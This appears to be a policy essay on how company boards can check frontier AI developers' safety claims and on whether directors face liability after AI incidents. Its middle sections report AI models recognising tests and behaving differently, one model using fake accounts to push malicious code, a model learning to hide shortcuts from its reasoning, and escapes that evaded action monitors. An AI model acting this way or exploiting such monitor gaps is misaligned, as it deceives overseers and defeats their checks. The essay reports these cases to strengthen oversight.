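Directors without technical training can most easily check whether the company has a process and followed it, because the evidence is mostly dates and signatures. If the safety framework promises an outside test before each release, a director can ask for a list of the last five releases and the date of each test report. She needs no expertise to see that a report arrived a week after the release. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers cover compliance with their safety frameworks, as opposed to the abilities of particular models.

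A director can also check whether reports agree with each other and with what staff say. Managers might report two containment failures in a quarter while staff anonymously report five. She won't know which number is right, but the difference needs an explanation. Agreement is less informative, because both reports may come from the same incomplete data.

Managers' past predictions are the best guide to their judgment, but hardly any board seems to keep a record of them. Suppose the safety team said in March that no model would be able to break into a corporate network on its own that year, and one did so in June. Even directors who know nothing about networks would learn that the team had underestimated progress. BP's board could likewise have noticed that managers never supplied the safety figures they had promised. Predictions need a number and a date, such as "fewer than three containment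 failures by December", because a vague one like "containment will keep improving" can hardly be proved wrong. Even a good record is weak evidence of how well managers can predict catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to have a record of predicting them.

No director can check directly that a model is safe. A professor of machine learning on the board would have a better-informed opinion than a retired banker, but would also be inferring it from tests. When managers say a model is safe, the banker should ask questions whose answers she can check: which tests they mean, who ran them, and what result would have stopped the release.

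### What a clean result is worth

Two illustrative examples show how little a good result may prove. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real developer.

A developer asks its new model for help with a weapon in 300 different ways, and the model refuses every time. If the model would help in 1% of such cases, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of refusing all 300 requests, so the test result cannot confidently rule out a 1% failure rate. At that rate, 100,000 similar requests after release would lead to about 1,000 failures.

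If an AI system passes every test, the results rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three divided by the number of tests. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but criminals will look for requests the testers did not think of.

Out of every 1,000 models like this one, 100 have a serious flaw. Managers, who want to release the model, give a clean report to 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. Independent auditors give a clean report to 90% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones.

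| | Flawed models that pass (of 100) | Sound models that pass (of 900) | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' report | 80 | 855 | 80 of 935, or 8.6% |
| Independent audit | 20 | 810 | 20 of 830, or 2.4% |

Before anyone reported, the chance of a serious flaw was 10%. The managers' report barely changes it, although they are right about nearly every sound model. The report's value depends mostly on how often they would give a flawed model a clean report. A director can get a rough idea of this by asking when managers last recommended against a release that the company wanted. If they never have, their approval is almost no evidence that a model is sound.

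The auditors wrongly fail 90 sound models, twice as many as the managers do. Of the models they fail, 47% have a serious flaw, so a board that hires strict auditors has to be willing to delay some releases that would have been fine.

### Why a model is harder to check than accounts

An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank, and a debt's due date doesn't change when someone examines it. But recent AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, and models can behave differently when they do.

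AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote explicitly in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

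A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that this suspicion had affected one of the model's choices, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimated whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. A lay director with an hour to spare could reasonably start with a report's limitations.

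A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs of the AISI hacking tests that went wrong in July. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad results as important evidence even if the model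 thought nothing was real, which managers may be tempted to give as a reason for dismissing them.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models were trained better or have become better at recognizing when they are being tested. Directors could not tell which from a chart of the results, because it would show the same improvement either way.

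An indicator can even improve because the underlying problem has become harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned, in part, to stop writing about shortcuts. A board that received only the first figure would probably have thought the problem was shrinking. Google reported both figures and gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

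Software that monitors what agents do, rather than what they write, also has limits. AISI had models try to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a manager's report that there were no alarms last quarter does not show that there were no escapes.

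Honest testers therefore present their counts as minimums. AISI does this with its figures on cheating because its monitor may miss some cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the December findings, adds that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than AISI expected. A test method that a board approved a year ago may therefore not work on a current model.

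### Outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

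Evaluators inside a company can see records that a visitor would not know to request. Their presence can also make managers more careful. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, the company found a set that the search had missed, which led it to discover a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage of the scan flagged, so a director might reasonably ask who checked Claude's work.

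The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. Examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Managers can influence the findings by narrowing the scope, and a delay can mean that the findings are published after the release they concern. Redaction may be justified to keep information from competitors or hackers, but it makes no sense for directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. The board should insist that evaluators send it their full report at the same time as they send it to managers.

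The board should also ask for the first draft of the AI evaluators' report. At Centro, an error in how debts were classified was corrected between the preliminary and final accounts, but neither the managers nor PwC told the directors. An expert witness explained that auditors normally settle corrections with managers and go to the board's audit committee only if managers refuse. AI evaluators who let a company check their facts could easily start handling corrections the same way.

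### Staff who can reach the board

Employees know things that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI's directors learned of an unapproved test of GPT-4 in 2022 because one of them met an employee in a hallway. Directors can learn of such problems more reliably through a formal channel, such as the quarterly reports of anonymous staff concerns under California's SB 53.

Staff can tell directors whether the managers' account matches what happened in the laboratory. Staff cannot always tell directors how much a discrepancy matters, because a tester sees only her own tests and may have a grievance or be wrong. Managers can influence what directors hear from staff by deciding who presents to the board, rehearsing the presentation, or dismissing people who talk too freely. Directors can make this harder by choosing which testers to meet, meeting them without managers present, and requiring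 the board's consent before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

### Technical directors and the board's own advisers

A director with technical training can ask questions that others would not think of, such as whether earlier versions of the model were trained on the test problems. She can also tell an evasive answer from a complicated one. But she relies on what managers show her and, like the other directors, works part-time. Shareholders of the drug company Clovis alleged that its directors, though well qualified, missed a misleading figure on their own slides.

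If a board has only one technical director, the other directors may leave the technical questions to her, as they might with a committee. If she used to work for the company or owns shares in it, her judgment may be as biased as the managers'. Two technical directors who sometimes disagree in front of the rest of the board would be more useful than one whom everyone believes.

The board can hire its own advisers to do work that part-time directors cannot, such as spending three weeks repeating a test. In the illustrative example, the board would pay for the stricter auditor, who passes only 20% of flawed models. Section 141(e) would normally protect directors who relied on such advisers. But managers still control the computers, the models and most of the data. They can offer an older version of the model, take weeks to grant access, or suggest a friendly firm that hopes for more work from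 the company. The board should therefore choose the adviser, set the fee and receive the report directly. At Star, KPMG found the weaknesses, and the failure was in what the chief executive did next.

These four sources all depend on management to some extent, but in different ways. A manager can narrow an evaluator's scope, intimidate a tester, charm a technical director or delay an adviser, but would find it much harder to do all four at once without leaving a contradiction that a layperson could notice. If the board of Anthropic or OpenAI can make only one change this year, the best choice would probably be to get the evaluators' full reports, because both companies already have evaluators and the change would cost almost nothing. The board of a smaller developer without evaluators should start by meeting privately with its testers.

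### Questions for a lay director

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did every release this year pass each test we promised, before it went out? | A list of releases and test reports with their dates, compiled by someone outside the release team |
| What result would have stopped this release? | A written limit, dated before the tests began |
| How many times did you run the test, and what failure rate does that rule out? | The number of runs, the highest rate they allow, and the number of uses expected in the first month |
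| Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test? | Results for runs with and without signs of suspicion, and an outside evaluator's opinion of them |
| Could this figure have improved without the model becoming safer? | A second measure that training did not target, such as shortcuts the model took but did not mention |
| What did the evaluators write before you commented on it? | Their first draft, and a list of every change, redaction and delay the company requested |
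| What did you predict a year ago, and what happened? | Last year's predictions, with numbers and dates, next to the results |
| Who on your staff disagrees with this recommendation? | A private meeting with that person and with a tester the director picks herself |

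## Whether directors would pay after an AI disaster

A director who never asks such questions would probably pay nothing herself, even if her company's model caused a disaster. Shareholders have to meet several requirements before a Delaware judge hears any evidence, and when they win a settlement, insurers usually pay it. Nobody appears to have sued OpenAI's directors over the Hugging Face incident, but a hypothetical suit can show where such a claim would succeed or fail.

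### Who could sue over Hugging Face

Suppose a former OpenAI engineer owns shares in the company and wants its directors to repay what the incident cost. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 327. Stockholder's derivative action* first requires her to have owned shares at the time of the conduct she complains about, or to have received them later by operation of law, for example by inheritance. If OpenAI gave her the shares in August 2026, she cannot sue over conduct in July. She must also keep her shares until the case ends.

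OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange in July 2026, so few people qualify to sue. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Microsoft could easily afford a suit but has a large business relationship to protect. The Foundation shares most of its directors with the company. Pension funds like those that sued Boeing could buy shares if OpenAI went public, but that would be too late to sue over this incident. The number of employees who held shares in July is not public, nor is whether any had signed away their right to inspect company records, which private companies often ask employees to do.

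### Getting the board's records

The engineer's next step is to request company records under § 220. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which narrowed that section in March 2025, determines what she can get. *Moran v. UNation, Inc* (Wright, 2025) sets out the steps. She must send the company a written demand under oath, made in good faith and for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. The demand must describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, she can go to court, where she must show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. OpenAI's admission that it should have responded sooner to early signals would help her show this.

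If she wins, she receives only formal records. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) lists the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took, but not staff messages about the June 27 alert. To get those messages, she would have to show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential. The shareholder in *Moran* obtained nearly everything he asked for, but Wright accepted his allegations as true because the company never sent a lawyer to court, and OpenAI would certainly send one.

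If managers briefed the directors on containment and the directors decided nothing, the company could argue that the phrase about actions excludes the briefing paper. OpenAI's structure is a larger obstacle. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and § 220 gives a shareholder of the company no right to inspect the records of the charity that controls it. She may therefore be unable to get the minutes most likely to show what directors knew, unless the company kept copies.

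Keeping no minutes does not protect a board from inspection, because the judge can order the company to produce their functional equivalent, such as an email summarizing a meeting. The company may redact passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose for the inspection. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), in *New Day, New Rules*, add that the records the company produces count as part of any complaint she files on the subject. The judge can therefore read the pages that favor the directors as well as those she quotes.

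### Why the board has the first say

The engineer could ask the board to sue, but she would then concede that the board can decide the matter fairly, and a court would nearly always respect its refusal. Most shareholders therefore skip the request and argue that it would have been futile.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in 2021, in another suit against Facebook's board. A judge asks whether each director gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained from it or faces that liability. The suit can proceed if the answer is yes for at least half the board, so the engineer needs a yes for five directors if the company has ten.

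Proving that the safety committee ignored a warning might not be enough. In November 2025, three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board, so she would still have to show that two more directors had heard the warning to reach the five she needs. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and it is unclear whether he owes the company's shareholders any duty.

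A claim against Sam Altman as chief executive might be easier to plead. Officers have no exculpation in a derivative suit, so gross negligence would be enough. The plaintiff would still need to show that at least half the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue him. Altman is one of them. The two directors who run significant OpenAI customers might be others, although a judge might want evidence of how much their companies depend on OpenAI. The plaintiff could look for other ties in the directors' independence questionnaires, which § 220 lists among the records a stockholder can inspect.

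A shareholder would find it harder to challenge directors' independence at a listed company. SB 21 presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction she is not a party to, if the board has found that she meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. A shareholder can rebut this only with "substantial and particularized facts". The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21's new rules on conflicts of interest in February 2026, and in June Judge Lori Will held in *Ayers v. Foley* that the presumption applies beyond the section that contains it. The presumption would help directors at Alphabet and Anthropic, but not at OpenAI while it remains private. It probably would not help a director who had ignored a red flag herself, because her conflict would come from her own potential liability rather than her ties to someone else.

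### What would show bad faith

The engineer must also set out facts suggesting that the directors knowingly failed in their duty. The table lists several things the records might contain and how a judge would probably treat each one. Nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers knows which of these, if any, the records contain.

| What the records might show | Likely effect on the claim against directors |
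|---|---|
| No director heard anything before July 20 | Sinks the red-flag claim and shifts attention to the officers |
| The company's board never discussed containment, and nobody reported to it on the subject | Helps under the reporting branch, though the directors would point to the safety committee |
| Directors heard about the June 27 alert, asked questions and accepted managers' assurance that the problem was minor | Hurts, because they tried |
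| Managers told directors in June that agents were reaching the internet and asked to stop the tests, and the directors refused in order to protect a release date | Probably enough for the suit to proceed |
| Directors learned of the July attack, let the same tests continue, and agents then attacked someone else | Probably the strongest claim of all |

On the public facts alone, a judge would probably dismiss the suit. OpenAI had a safety committee, and its staff investigated the alerts and took the software server offline for repairs before restarting the tests in July. The repair failed, but judges do not treat that as bad faith.

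The engineer must also show that the directors' failure caused the company a loss. OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks, and it will owe penalties if California wins its case. It is not public whether the company has paid Hugging Face anything. A disaster that killed thousands of people would make the company's loss easy to prove, but she would still have to show that the directors could have prevented the disaster.

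### Exculpation, indemnification and insurance

Even if the records were damning and the judge let the suit proceed, the directors would still have several protections. An exculpation clause under § 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *Title 8 Corporations* does not stop an oversight claim, which alleges bad faith. In a June 2026 post on *The D&O Diary*, a blog about directors' insurance, Meson warns directors that a company's decision to build or adopt AI exposes them personally for this reason. But the clause does remove the shareholder's fallback claim, so the directors owe nothing if the trial shows that they were honest but grossly careless.

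Section 145 covers indemnification, which is a company's promise to bear its directors' costs. The company may pay their lawyers during the case if they promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. When outsiders sue, the company may also cover damages and settlements for directors who acted in good faith. It generally may not cover damages or settlements in a derivative suit, because that money goes to the company, which would be paying itself.

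Large companies buy Side A insurance, which pays for directors when the company cannot. The policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law, but only after a final court ruling that the director committed them. Directors therefore want to settle before a verdict that could make them lose their cover. Shareholders want to settle too, because after such a verdict they might be able to collect only from the directors' personal assets.

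After the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, shareholders sued Meta's directors, accusing them of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations at Facebook. They also said the board had improperly agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to shield Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) calls it the first trial of an oversight claim. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence.

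Meta's shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. In April 2026 the court approved a $190 million settlement, less than 3% of that, which insurers will pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the money goes to Meta, not to investors, and that Meta promised a code of conduct for directors on conflicts of interest and legal compliance. Insurers also funded the first Boeing settlement and paid $240 million in the Wells Fargo case, which arose after employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

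Outside directors hardly ever pay anything themselves. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid out of their own pockets. Even in the TransUnion case, insurance covered about $10 million of the $23.5 million, and the family that had bought the company paid most of the rest.

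The best-known exceptions are Enron, whose outside directors paid a total of about $13 million of their own money, and WorldCom, whose outside directors paid about $25 million. Both companies had gone bankrupt after huge frauds, and their insurance was far too small to cover the losses. An AI disaster could also bankrupt a company and cause losses far larger than its insurance.

Bankruptcy would also remove some of the engineer's obstacles. A court-appointed trustee would own the company's claims and hold its records, and could sue without the old board's permission. Any money the trustee recovered from the directors would go to creditors, who could include victims with claims for damages. The trustee would still have to prove bad faith, because the exculpation clause would apply to the trustee too.

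Directors may also have less insurance protection than they used to. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' cover. It excludes claims arising from almost any use, deployment or development of AI, which for a frontier developer would cover nearly the whole business. The public record does not show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors have accepted such a clause. Wealthy developers can probably negotiate narrower wording or insure themselves, but both options become less reliable as the possible loss grows.

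### Moving to Texas or Nevada

A developer can also incorporate in a state whose law protects directors more. Unless the company's charter says otherwise, Nevada's statute makes directors liable for damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Nevada's Supreme Court has held that a director is liable only if she knew her conduct was wrongful. Directors who deliberately ignored a danger that involved no violation of law might therefore be in bad faith in Delaware but owe nothing in Nevada, depending on how a judge interpreted "intentional misconduct".

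Texas made similar changes in May 2025. A listed Texas company can also set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, that shareholders must own before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of shares. Tesla adopted the full 3% within days of the law's passage. Texas law already governs SpaceX's board.

Reincorporating in another state after a disaster would not help directors much, because Delaware law would normally still govern what they had done before the move. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed TripAdvisor to move to Nevada without special scrutiny, partly because no suit against its directors was pending or threatened. A board that expects a disaster therefore has a reason to move well before it happens, when shareholders may see no particular reason to object.

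### The suits that exist

In May 2026, Bongiorno and colleagues found no Delaware court ruling on an oversight claim about AI risk, and there appears to have been none since. Shareholders have started to sue over AI, but their suits concern matters that existing law clearly covers.

The largest suit concerns Google's training data. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes a complaint that shareholder Phil Rosen filed in a California federal court on November 11, 2026. He accuses 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, of letting Google train its models on pirated books, copied music and people's recorded voices. He wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay and better oversight of copyright and privacy compliance. He also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent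 $169.6 billion buying back its own shares, because investors did not know about these legal risks. Rosen gives no figure for damages, and Alphabet had not responded by late November.

Rosen has an advantage over the OpenAI engineer because he can point to specific laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he alleges breaches of copyright and of an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects voiceprints. He can also cite warnings, because authors and artists had been suing Google over training data since 2023. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* takes its title from his language.

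But a lawsuit against a company is only an accusation, and Google can argue that its training is lawful. Directors who accept their lawyers' honest advice on an unsettled question are not knowingly breaking the law. Rosen bases most of his allegations on his lawyers' investigation. He expects to find more evidence once the court lets him demand it, but the court may never do so.

Other shareholders have brought similar claims. In August 2026 one sued Apple's directors and executives over copyrighted training data (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). A month later an Oklahoma pension fund sued Alphabet's board over years of privacy violations (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches*, 2026). In November the CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a Delaware challenge to Meta's plan for raising AI capital. None of these suits is about catastrophic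 AI risk.

The suits that do address catastrophic AI risk, such as California's complaint against OpenAI, name companies and not directors. In the same month as California's complaint, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court. In that suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the developers know they cannot reliably control their systems. The complaint asks for a court order, not damages. It quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

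Either suit could still matter to directors. If a judge ordered a developer to stop some kind of test, continuing it would violate the law, and a board that knowingly allowed it would be disloyal under *Massey*. Shareholders might also get evidence from a public trial that they would not have obtained under § 220.

### Whether liability changes what directors do

A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that damages should barely worry an outside director. Suppose her inattention adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. If one happens, a suit against her has a 10% chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, and if it survives, she has a 2% chance of losing her entire $20 million fortune. Her expected loss from inattention is $400, less than an average S&P 500 director earns in half a day.

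She would lose more, on average, from damage to her reputation. If the disaster also gives her a 50% chance of losing five years of board fees (about $1.7 million), inattention costs her another $8,400 on average. That is still a small amount, but it is 21 times the expected damages. Most people also care about their reputation for reasons other than income.

Both figures leave out the outcomes that matter most. After an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of humanity, there might be no working court, no solvent insurer and no shareholders interested in suing. A director who thinks only about lawsuits would give those outcomes no weight. The law can therefore influence the risk of such outcomes only indirectly, by punishing smaller failures that have the same causes. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed something like this for companies, with courts able to award punitive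 damages for a modest AI accident when it came from behavior that could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, by contrast, directors usually face little liability for a near miss, because it costs the company little and leaves shareholders little to recover.

The stronger argument for liability is that suits reveal what directors knew. Roy Shapira attributes much of the duty's force to this, and the Meta settlement is consistent with his view. Insurers were going to pay the money, so the most obvious burden left for the defendants was testifying in public, which the settlement also spared them. Fear of exposure may make directors behave better beforehand, or it may only make them settle before they have to testify. SB 21 has weakened this threat too, because minutes drafted by lawyers are less embarrassing than emails.

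Settlements can also include reforms to how a company is run. Boeing agreed to an ombudsperson program for employees with safety concerns, and Alphabet agreed to create a board committee for risk and compliance. Shareholders' lawyers have a motive to exaggerate the value of such reforms, because courts consider them when setting legal fees. Specific reforms can still be useful. A settlement over Hugging Face could give the safety committee its own analysts, which would probably do more good than paying OpenAI another $200 million.

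Liability probably makes outside directors read their board papers and respond to clear warnings, because they have reputations to protect and little to gain from a release. It has much less influence on a founder with billions of dollars in shares. It is also slow. The court approved the Cambridge Analytica settlement eight years after the scandal broke in 2018, and frontier AI could change radically over a similar period.

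### Proposals to make directors and officers pay

One proposal would make executives personally certify safety. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify their companies' accounts, and a willfully false certificate can mean 20 years in prison. An AI version could require the chief executive to certify that the company ran every test in its safety framework before release. That statement is either true or false, whereas "the model is safe" is a matter of opinion. But the signer can still claim ignorance. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the 2002 rule, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

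Lawmakers could instead require companies to recover executives' pay. US stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover bonuses that were based on accounts the company later has to correct. This applies even if the executive did nothing wrong, and the company is not allowed to insure her against the loss. A similar rule could apply when a company discovers that it released a model in breach of its own framework. Nobody would have to prove bad faith, and the rule would apply after a near miss as well as a disaster. But it would give executives a motive to avoid discovering breaches, so someone outside management, such as internal audit, would have to look for them. The rule would also have to cover shares, since a founder may take almost no bonus.

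A negligence standard would go further. Armour and Gordon proposed one for the directors and officers of giant banks, and UK directors already owe ordinary care. The usual objection is that it would drive good people off boards. After the TransUnion ruling in 1985, directors' liability insurance became scarce and expensive and some directors resigned, so Delaware's legislature authorized exculpation clauses the following year. The ruling's effect is hard to isolate because many kinds of liability insurance were in crisis at the time. British companies fill their boards without exculpation clauses, but their directors are rarely sued.

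The objection is more serious for frontier AI than for most industries. An independent expert on frontier models has attractive work elsewhere and may not want to risk her savings for a part-time board seat. A retired executive who wants the prestige is more likely to accept. Strict liability could therefore leave the board with fewer of the people it most needs. Capping damages would help, as would protecting directors who voted against the decision and recorded their reasons.

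The objection is much weaker for a chief executive, who has far more to gain from the job and can already owe damages for gross negligence. But the board usually decides whether to sue the chief executive, and it may have chosen him, praised him and approved his plans. Lawmakers could keep the liability standard as it is and let someone outside the board decide whether to sue. At OpenAI, that could be the Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, and at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both would need their own lawyers and access to the company's records.
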